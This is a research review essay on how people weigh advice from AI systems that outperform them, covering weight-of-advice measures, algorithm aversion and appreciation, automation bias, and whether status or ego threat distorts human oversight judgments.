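# Status threat from capable AI and its effect on human oversight judgments

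## How reliance on advice is measured, and what counts as distortion

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), an AI system usually proposes an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. The European Union's AI Act calls for such oversight in high-stakes applications, and a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally responsible for the result. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out that AI now equals and sometimes exceeds human performance in several high-stakes fields, including medical diagnosis. The person checking an AI system may therefore be worse at the task than the system is.

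A radiologist estimates from a hand X-ray that a child's skeletal age is 120 months. The hospital's software, whose typical error is half of hers, estimates 140, and she has to decide what to record. She may overrule the software because she knows something about the child that it was not given, because she is tired, or because she overestimates her own skill. She may also dislike being outperformed. Status threat is the perceived risk of losing rank or respect, here because an AI performs better than oneself or erases one's lead over one's peers. Ego threat (or self-threat) is a blow to one's private view of one's own competence. The radiologist can feel ego threat when she is alone, but if a colleague can see both figures, her status is also at risk. We cannot tell from her decision alone which of these factors, if any, influenced it.

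### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists study such decisions with the judge-advisor design. A participant, the judge, gives a numerical estimate, then sees an adviser's estimate, then gives a final one. The adviser can be another person, the average of a group or an algorithm. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

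A radiologist who records 126 months has moved 6 of the 20 months towards the software's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39. The mean rose to 0.48 when the adviser's description suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues compare these figures with 0.5, the right weight for two equally accurate and independent estimates. The shortfall is called egocentric discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two common explanations for it: people anchor on their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Neither explanation involves a threat. Most of the studies in the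 meta-analysis were also anonymous, so they lacked the audience that status threat would normally need.

Researchers usually code a move away from the advice as zero, so a judge who lowers an estimate from 120 to 115 in defiance of the software's higher figure looks the same as one who ignores it. If threat ever produces defiance, researchers using this coding will miss it. They also cut values above 1, where the judge moves past the advice, back to 1. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, this happens in about 6% of cases. Averages can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.4 can result from everyone moving two-fifths of the way to the advice, or from two in five people adopting it fully while the rest ignore it.

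Measured reliance on advice can depend heavily on the averaging method. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants revised forecasts after advice from an "enterprise" AI or a "personal" AI. Fitting a single weight to all rounds together gave 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for the personal one. Averaging within each participant first, and then across participants, gave 0.38 and 0.41, which reverses the order. The pooled fit gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. Comparing weights from different studies is therefore unreliable, and comparing conditions within the same experiment is much safer.

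### How much weight is right

Whether 0.3 is too little depends on how accurate the two sources are. Suppose that both are unbiased, that their errors are independent, and that those errors have standard deviations $s_h$ for the human and $s_a$ for the AI. If the judge puts weight $w$ on the AI, the variance of the final error is $(1-w)^2 s_h^2 + w^2 s_a^2$, and the weight that makes it smallest is

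$$w^* = \frac{s_h^2}{s_h^2 + s_a^2}$$

If the radiologist's errors have a standard deviation of 10 months and the software's have a standard deviation of 5, the best weight for the software's estimate is 100/125, or 0.8.

| Weight on the AI | Age recorded (months) | Typical error (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 126 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 132 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 136 | 4.5 |
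| 1 | 140 | 5.0 |

With a weight of 0.3 on the software's advice, the radiologist does better than she would alone but worse than the software would alone. The same is true of any weight below 0.6, including equal weighting. At 0.8 she improves on the software by half a month. When the AI is this much better, human input improves on its estimate only within a fairly narrow range of weights, and ordinary discounting falls well outside that range.

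Errors are rarely independent, because radiologists and software learn from similar images and can stumble over the same ones. Physicists meet the same problem when they combine measurements from different instruments, and Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives the general solution. With a correlation $\rho$ between the two errors, the best weight on the AI becomes

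$$w^* = \frac{s_h^2 - \rho s_h s_a}{s_h^2 + s_a^2 - 2\rho s_h s_a}$$

The more the two sources share their mistakes, the less the weaker one adds and the more weight the stronger one should get. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises the best weight for the software's figure from 0.8 to about 0.9. The radiologist's own figure should get no weight when the correlation reaches 0.5, which is the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. Above 0.5, the formula gives her figure a negative weight, so the best estimate lies past the software's figure, on the side away from hers. Lista warns that results in this range depend heavily on the exact correlation, which nobody in a clinic is likely to know.

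People tend to neglect overlap between the AI's information and their own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a decision-maker who treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence even though it partly rests on facts she has already counted. In their model, an informative recommendation makes her decisions worse when overlap is moderate and the AI is weak. This result is theoretical, but it identifies a source of bad judgment unrelated to pride. The framework also allows for justified resistance to advice. If a physician has made useful bedside observations that never reached the AI, an average error rate understates how much weight her own view deserves.

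In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that takes such case-by-case information into account. In two experiments, 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots, rated their confidence, saw the answer and confidence of one of seven openly artificial advisers, and answered again. A Bayesian model computed the best final answer from everything the participant could have known on that trial. In the first experiment, an adviser built to be 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant raised participants' accuracy by 16 points. They still scored 6 points below the adviser and 12 below the model, although they had noticed that the adviser was better than they were. In the second experiment, the researchers showed participants their own accuracy and the adviser's before each block of trials, but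 participants still made errors in combining the advice with their own judgments.

Zonca and colleagues deliberately kept trust-building, social framing and pressure to conform out of the design. Participants also fell 4 points short of the model when the adviser only matched their own performance, so they had no superiority to resent. A weight below the optimum is therefore not evidence of status threat, even when the shortfall is large and the adviser is superior. The study also does not rule out ego threat as part of the larger loss with the better adviser, because it measured accuracy and confidence but not wounded pride.

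### Accepting or rejecting an answer

An overseer often has to choose between fixed options, such as signing a report or sending it back. For such choices, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure called switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. Switching is an improvement only if the AI was right. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting AI advice that is correct or would have improved the judgment, while over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong.

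To tell appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance, a researcher needs the person's first answer, the AI's advice, the person's final answer and the correct answer. If the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the answer is under-reliance. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used this scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a study of disease classification. Cases where the person and the AI agree from the start are uninformative, because the person had already reached the same answer without the advice. Outside the laboratory, reliance is much harder to measure when an overseer sees the AI's answer first, because there is no record of what she would have said without it.

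Counts of the two errors still mix up two different weaknesses. Discrimination is how well a reviewer tells correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. Response bias is her general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, whatever the quality of the output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, borrowed the distinction from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for separating a faint signal from noise, and Berger and colleagues applied it to advice-taking. Let the hit rate $H$ be the share of correct advice that people follow and the false-alarm rate $F$ the share of incorrect advice that they follow. With $z$ as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve,

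$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $d'$ measures how well a reviewer can tell good advice from bad, and it is zero for a reviewer who cannot. A positive $c$ means the reviewer leans towards rejecting advice, and a negative $c$ means the reviewer leans towards accepting it.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and specialists' readings of colonoscopies. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they rejected its answer 80% of the time. Those pooled rates correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6, which indicate weak discrimination and a clear leaning towards rejection. This leaning reduced accuracy. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the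 person and was right in about 21, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. People reached the right answer in roughly 17 or 18 of those 34 disagreements, compared with the 21 they would have got right by always following the AI.

That calculation also shows why a $c$ of zero is not a standard of good judgment. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI and has trouble spotting its errors should lean towards accepting its answers. She will then accept some wrong ones, and each counts as over-reliance even though acceptance was her best policy. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) address this by splitting the loss in two. They define an ideal decision-maker who must accept the AI's answer in disputes exactly as often as the real participants did, but who picks the best occasions to do so. The gap between this constrained ideal and an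 unconstrained one is the loss from relying too much or too little. The gap between the constrained ideal and the participants' actual score is the loss from poor discrimination.

Overall accuracy cannot substitute for this kind of analysis, because two groups can be equally accurate while one demands much stronger evidence before accepting advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises this possibility as an objection to evaluations that report only performance and agreement with the AI. Trust questionnaires are also insufficient, because a person may distrust a system and still follow it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour and found 22, of which 20 used novices. Conclusions about expert overseers therefore involve a good deal of extrapolation.

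### When threat counts as distortion

Status threat distorts a judgment if it changes how much weight a person gives the same advice when the information about the advice's accuracy hasn't changed. In accept-or-reject decisions, it distorts her judgment if it changes how readily she accepts the same outputs or how well she tells correct outputs from incorrect ones. The same test applies to ego threat. A clean experiment would give two groups of radiologists the same X-rays, software estimates, track record for the software and time to decide. Only one group would learn that colleagues will see how each radiologist compares with the software. Any difference in the weight the two groups gave the estimates would then be an effect of status threat.

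Few manipulations separate threat from information that cleanly. Telling someone that an AI has outperformed her may hurt, but it also gives her a good reason to rely on the AI more. Suppose a radiologist believes the software's errors are 10 months, the same as her own, and then learns that they are actually 5. If the errors are independent, the best weight for her to give its advice rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the weight she actually gives it rises only from 0.4 to 0.5, threat may have limited the increase, or she may have been slow to adjust, as the dot-watchers were. Researchers can't tell which without a comparison group that receives the same news in an unthreatening form. A reviewer may also discount advice merely because an algorithm produced it (algorithm aversion), or favour it for that reason (algorithm appreciation), without feeling outranked.

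The test detects a change in reliance, which is not necessarily harmful. A radiologist who would otherwise have given the software's advice a weight of 1, copying it exactly, makes a smaller error if injured pride lowers that weight to 0.8. Threat could also increase reliance, for example if she lost confidence and approved whatever the software produced. Researchers need to measure the effect's size, direction and impact on accuracy separately.

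These questions also apply to scalable oversight, a family of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects its case. A judge who feels threatened by AI could therefore reject more often in consultancy. In debate, she could not act on a general reluctance to defer to AI in this way, because every verdict sides with one AI against another. If threat has an effect there, it would more likely make her cling to her own first opinion or read both sides with less care.

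## When people underuse or overuse advice from a better algorithm

People discount advice from one another, so they would probably give a better algorithm too little weight even if they didn't mind being outperformed. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants showed the usual egocentric discounting. They also formed opinions of advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. *Seeking advice* describes egocentric discounting as the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgments.

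People also discount each other's advice, so researchers must find a larger discount for algorithmic advice to show that people resist algorithms as such. They must find a further discount on top of that to show that people resist an algorithm because it is better than they are.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted from application data how real students had ranked among their classmates, while a statistical model did the same. In the main version, some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's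 for ten more students would determine a bonus of up to $10. In the other two studies, participants instead predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers.

The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers, and every group would have earned more by choosing the model. Yet participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had watched both forecasters. Of the 741 who had watched both, 610 had seen the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only participants who had seen this, the drop in choosing the model remained statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

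Losing to a statistical model could hurt a participant's pride, so ego threat is one possible explanation. The last of the five studies is evidence against ego threat as the main explanation. Participants chose between the model and the forecasts of a stranger who had taken part earlier. They had no pride at stake in the stranger's forecasts, but seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. People did bet on the model more readily against a stranger than against themselves, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. But that comparison uses results from two separate experiments, and ordinary overconfidence would produce the same gap.

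In the first study, participants who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen it perform gave ratings of 2.5 to 2.6. Confidence in their own forecasts hardly varied with what they had seen. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen both their own and the model's performance estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right. They estimated the model's at 6.5 ranks, when it was really about 4.3. On average, then, they underrated the model without overrating themselves, but still thought the model was the better forecaster.

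Part of the lost confidence was a reasonable correction. Participants in the airline study who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. The mistake was to then choose a forecaster with twice the model's error. Even among participants who thought the model was closer to perfect than they were, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

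Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this could reasonably forgive a person's error but not a formula's, because the formula will repeat it. This reasoning did not apply to the student forecasts that determined the bonus, however, because participants got no feedback to learn from while making them.

### The same advice under two labels

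Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked whether people discount an algorithm's advice more than a person's when the advice is identical. For the advice, they used averages of earlier participants' estimates, which they could truthfully attribute to either people or an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, saw the advice under one of the two labels and estimated again.

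| Task | Participants | Weight, "algorithm" label | Weight, "people" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with one other person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People gave the advice more weight every time it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the field, to predict the result of the attraction task. On average, the researchers expected the algorithm's advice to get 0.14 less weight than the human advice, but it got 0.12 more.

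People showed algorithm appreciation but still gave the algorithm too little weight. In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the true figure was 164, yet people on average moved less than halfway towards the advice. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person in a pool of 314, and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of all 314. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, the best weight is 0.5 for the single person and 314/315, or almost 1, for the average of all 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they fell much further short of the best weight for the algorithm even though they relied on it more.

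These results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues gave participants no record of the algorithm's performance. The control groups in the 2015 studies also had no record, and they preferred the model or were indifferent. Other participants were reluctant to use the model after they had seen it make mistakes. Later authors have often cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, which Dietvorst and colleagues did not claim.

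The two teams also made different comparisons. One tested whether people give more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, and the other asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human forecaster, usually themselves. Logg and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by borrowing the airline task, again with no performance record. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, but people trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's, so the 22-point gap seems to come from how people regard themselves. Overconfidence explains the gap well enough. Ego threat seems a weaker explanation, since participants chose before making an estimate or seeing the algorithm make one. The preference for algorithmic advice did not extend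 to national security professionals, who heavily discounted advice from both algorithms and people.

### What the meta-analyses add

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It measures effects as $d$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with positive values meaning a preference for AI over humans. The pooled $d$ was 0.27 for decisions where people see AI as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and −0.50 for all other decisions. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting as examples of tasks where people tend to prefer AI.

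Results vary widely around these averages. In an analysis that excludes eight outliers, reported in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the 80% prediction interval for a new study of the favourable kind runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so such a study could plausibly find mild aversion. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an overall $d$ of −0.21 in another meta-analysis, which covers two decades of experiments on consumers. They describe consumers' resistance to AI as rapidly changing and often an artefact of how researchers study it.

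Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, and stronger when each participant saw only the AI or only the human. It was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, while aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. The unemployment result fits the idea that people resent machines that might take their jobs, but the support is weak because countries differ in many other ways and the comparison included no measure of threat. The meta-analysis also compares AI with humans, not with the weight that would have been most accurate, so people can under-rely on AI even when $d$ is positive, as they did in the photograph task.

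Appreciation was also stronger in what people said than in what they did. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot first, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human adviser, by 0.92 standard deviations. But average donations did not differ reliably: £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. A donation has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show under-reliance or over-reliance, but it gives reason not to infer either from ratings of trust.

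Conversely, people can be warier of an algorithm yet follow it just as often. In the first of two experiments in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), 46 members of the public looked at X-rays and accepted or rejected advice on whether a bone was broken. They accepted 82% of correct advice and 26% of incorrect advice, regardless of whether it supposedly came from an AI or from other participants. But they took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice. In a model of their response times, a higher threshold explained the delay, meaning that they gathered more evidence before accepting or rejecting the advice. The hesitation persisted in the second experiment, where the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists. This extra care takes a little time, but it is under-reliance only if people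 also reject more good advice.

### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output with too little checking. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where a person overlooks something because the aid did not flag it.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found a severe case of overuse. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer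 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. In a repeat of that experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The next three experiments added financial incentives for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
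|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer always shown | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI answer always shown | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Payment helped, because participants consulted the AI less often and overrode it more when money was at stake, but their choices still served them poorly. Declining a question lost them nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In the last experiment, paid participants who saw the AI's answer were right 14% of the time and wrong about 79% of the time.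 They lost an average of 6.5 cents a question, while those without AI lost less than a cent.

Relying on the AI may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been because the AI was usually wrong. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail, and some more advanced models answered most of the same questions correctly much of the time. A person who has mostly had good answers from AI has some reason to expect another. Participants' confidence is harder to justify. In the one experiment that measured it, unpaid participants with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average and were right 10% of the time. Without AI, average confidence was 30 and accuracy was 28%. It remains untested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree with an AI that is usually right.

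People discounted the adviser in one experiment and deferred to it almost completely in the other, and one likely reason is the order of events. Logg and colleagues' participants committed to an estimate before they saw the advice, which gave them something to defend or anchor on. The film participants didn't write an answer first, and many had no idea what the answer was. If this explanation is right, the same overseer might underuse AI advice when she records her own judgment beforehand and overuse it when she sees the AI's answer first. Nobody has yet tested this directly with these two tasks.

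Omissions in AI advice are easier to miss. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, with the option of using a chatbot's plan. The researchers had deleted one key step from each chatbot plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check the advice thoroughly and left out key information. In a second study of 300 participants, those randomly assigned to see the chatbot's plan ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves. So contact with a capable system does not always lower people's view of their own ability. These participants, though, had received help without being told that the AI was better at planning than they were.

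### Why human-AI teams fall short

People working with an AI perform worse when they rely on it too little or too much. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than people alone when they outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed them.

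Ordinary egocentric discounting could produce that pattern without any threat. Suppose that a radiologist and her software make independent errors, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 months, and that she gives the software's advice a weight of 0.3. If she is the more accurate one, the standard deviation of her final error is

$$\sqrt{(0.7 \times 5)^2 + (0.3 \times 10)^2} \approx 4.6,$$

which is better than her 5 months alone. With the accuracies reversed, as in the earlier example, it is 7.2 months, which is much worse than the software's 5. The same habit that is nearly harmless with a weaker adviser becomes expensive with a stronger one. Teams could therefore fall further behind as AI improves even if people's attitudes to it never changed.

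Later results agree. The people in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets and the people who watched dots in Zonca and colleagues' experiment would have been right more often if they had always followed the better adviser, and both groups erred mainly by using good advice too little. On the film questions, people did worse because they deferred too much, and an average over many experiments can include both kinds of error.

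### What favours each error

Seeing an algorithm make mistakes pushes people towards relying on it too little. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *Advice from artificial intelligence* and concluded that people tend to hold past mistakes against an AI adviser more than against a human one. Logg and colleagues mention one exception, an older experiment in which people still preferred an expert system's answers to logic problems after seeing it err. When people can't see a mistake, as with the cartoon turtle, they have little reason to rely on the advice less. An overseer is in a similar position when she can't check an AI's answer herself and never learns whether it was right.

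The type of task affects how people use AI advice mainly because they believe AI is better at some tasks than others. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave people identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and told everyone it was 80% accurate. Most participants thought AI was better than the average person at dating paintings, recognising cities and guessing incomes, and on those tasks they changed their answers more often when the advice carried the AI label. For spotting sarcasm, 80% thought people were better, and the human label had more influence. When people did change an answer, they changed it by similar amounts under either label. Beliefs about the source therefore seem to affect mainly whether people use advice, and less how far they follow it. On the painting task, the advice improved accuracy by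 11.8 percentage points under the AI label and 7.1 under the human label.

Self-confidence makes people use advice less. Dietvorst and colleagues' second study varied it as a side effect of its payment rules. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others faced stricter rules. The easy rule raised people's confidence in their own forecasts from 2.7 to 3.2 on the five-point scale, but their confidence in the model stayed about the same. They then chose the model less often, although it would still have earned them more. Self-confidence was also lower among the event planners who asked the chatbot for help. Because high confidence and status threat may both lead people to reject advice, a study of status threat needs to measure confidence separately. People also accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify its forecasts even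 slightly, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

Knowing an algorithm's track record should correct both errors, but the effect depends on how people learn it. The forecasters in the 2015 studies saw every prediction beside the true result, so each miss was conspicuous and they had to work out the averages themselves. A summary figure gives the average without showing the individual misses. In the surveys behind *In Praise of Computation*, respondents divided about equally between a human and an algorithm. Many were willing to shift towards the algorithm once they learned something about it, but many others were unmoved. Even after seeing their own accuracy and the adviser's, participants in Zonca and colleagues' dot-watching study still combined the two judgments imperfectly.

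## What being outperformed by an AI does to trust and reliance

Wounded pride may be another reason people underuse an algorithm that outperforms them. The argument is that when a person compares herself with an AI at a skill she cares about and comes off worse, her view of her own competence suffers, which is called ego threat. She then defends herself by belittling the AI, withdrawing from it or caring less about the skill, and so gives its advice less weight than she otherwise would.

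The psychologist Abraham Tesser described the first three steps in his self-evaluation maintenance model (1988), with human rivals in mind. Tesser assumed that people want to think well of themselves. Another person's success can raise or lower someone's self-evaluation, depending on how close the two are and how much the skill matters to her. If a radiologist's close friend wins a piano competition and she does not play, she can take some pride in the friend's success. If the friend is also a radiologist and reads scans better than she does, the success hurts, and it hurts more than a stranger's would. She can ease the pain by seeing less of the friend, deciding that reading scans is not so important to her, or narrowing the gap between them, either by practising or by persuading herself that the friend isn't really that good.

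Tesser's model concerns self-esteem, so applying it to advice taking requires separate evidence. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) provides some from four experiments with human advisers. Participants who did not feel powerful gave experts' advice more weight than novices' advice, while those who felt powerful discounted both. The powerful participants' competitive feelings towards the adviser and greater confidence helped to explain the difference. When the researchers led powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, these participants also gave experts' advice more weight than novices' advice. An overseer similarly has power over the AI whose work she accepts or rejects, but the experiments examined feelings of power, not the effect of being outperformed by an adviser.

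### Whether people treat an AI as a rival

People have no reason to resent being outperformed by an AI, or to feel threatened by it, until they learn that it has happened. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked participants to design computer games with an AI coding agent and had others act as customers. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, games that an AI designed on its own outperformed those of the human producers, who included both amateurs and professional creatives. The producers did not expect this.

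People may even think better of themselves after seeing an AI's work. In Reich and Teeny's *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (2025), participants saw a piece of work labeled as coming from either a generative AI or another survey participant, then rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could have produced something better. The work was identical under both labels.

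| Work shown | Participants | Confidence, "AI" label | Confidence, "person" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 400 | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Pencil drawing | 399 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem (actually by Robert Frost) | 400 | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Short story | 400 | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Cartoon caption | 401 | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Short story, repeated | about 400 | 5.36 | 4.37 |
| Factual paragraph | about 400 | 3.05 | 3.03 |

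The extra confidence did not reflect greater ability. When participants in the cartoon study wrote captions, those who had seen a caption labeled as AI-written thought their own were funnier than the other participants thought theirs were. Three raters who did not know which label each participant had seen found no difference between the groups' captions. Confidence did affect what people were willing to do. After reading the story, 23.5% of participants in the AI group agreed to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% in the other group.

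The participants did not think that the AI was better than they were, so the boost in their confidence does not rule out ego threat. They rated the AI as a worse creative writer, artist or comedian than a human peer, and as about equal to a human at factual writing, where the boost disappeared. In two further experiments with 800 participants each, Reich and Teeny described the author as having more or less emotional depth or authenticity. The more impressive description lowered participants' confidence in themselves equally for AI and human authors. People therefore seem to compare themselves with an AI much as they do with another person, based on how good they believe it is. A reviewer who wrongly believes that AI can't write well might overrate her own corrections to its prose without feeling threatened.

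Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021), in *When people are defeated by artificial intelligence in a competition task*, studied people who knew that they had lost. Participants took turns with an opponent to remove sticks from a screen, and whoever took the last stick lost. The researchers programmed the game so that participants always lost. About half believed that they were playing another person, but everyone was playing the computer. In three experiments, two in Japan (74 and 788 participants) and one with 500 Americans, participants attributed the loss more to their own ability and their opponent's than to effort or luck, whether or not they thought they had played a person.

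The competitive feelings that Tost and colleagues observed may be weaker towards machines. Asbach (2024), in *Do I want to work with this AI?*, cites earlier research in which people made lower bids against computers than against humans. In his own auction experiment with 613 participants, he measured how far people bid past a set limit to beat a human opponent. They overbid less when the opponent had help, and it made no difference whether the help came from a person or an AI.

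### How much losing hurts

*Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, an experiment summarized by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, comes closest to testing ego threat directly. Participants solved visual puzzles against what they believed was an AI, then saw made-up times showing that they had won or lost. Losers rated their sense of agency (their feeling of control over what they did and achieved) at 4.06, compared with 5.00 for winners. Losers also believed less in their ability at the task (3.30 compared with 3.63). Their belief in their general ability did not fall, and they were no more anxious about AI than the winners.

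So losing to an AI lowered people's view of their competence at one task but did not damage their self-image more broadly. The experiment had no human opponent, however, and losing to a person might have had the same effect. A loss of confidence can also be reasonable, because people who lose a real puzzle contest learn something about their skill at puzzles. In this experiment, though, the times were not real.

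In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) compared AI with human helpers and measured self-threat with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". In the first of two experiments, 761 working adults in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In the scenario, they either asked for help or were offered it without asking, and the helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor.

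| Help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from colleague | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Requested from AI | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Unrequested, from colleague | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| Unrequested, from AI | 2.70 | 4.91 |

People found requested help more threatening from the AI than from the colleague, by about half a standard deviation. Harari and Amir suggest that people feel less diminished by a colleague's help because they can return the favour. Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help for both sources, with no reliable difference between the AI and the colleague, but people were less willing to accept it from the AI. Something other than self-threat must explain this difference in willingness, since the AI's unrequested help was, if anything, slightly less threatening.

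The second experiment, with 571 participants, used only an AI built into presentation software. Self-threat averaged 2.47 when people had asked for help, 2.93 when the AI offered it unprompted and 2.84 when the AI produced a draft without asking. An unprompted offer also lowered willingness to accept help by 0.50 points. Each extra point of self-threat was associated with a 0.47-point drop in willingness, so the 0.46-point rise in threat would account for about 0.22 points, a little under half of the drop. This estimate assumes that threat caused the reluctance, but people who found the offer annoying or intrusive may also have rated it as more threatening. Harari and Amir acknowledge that loss of control could also play a part.

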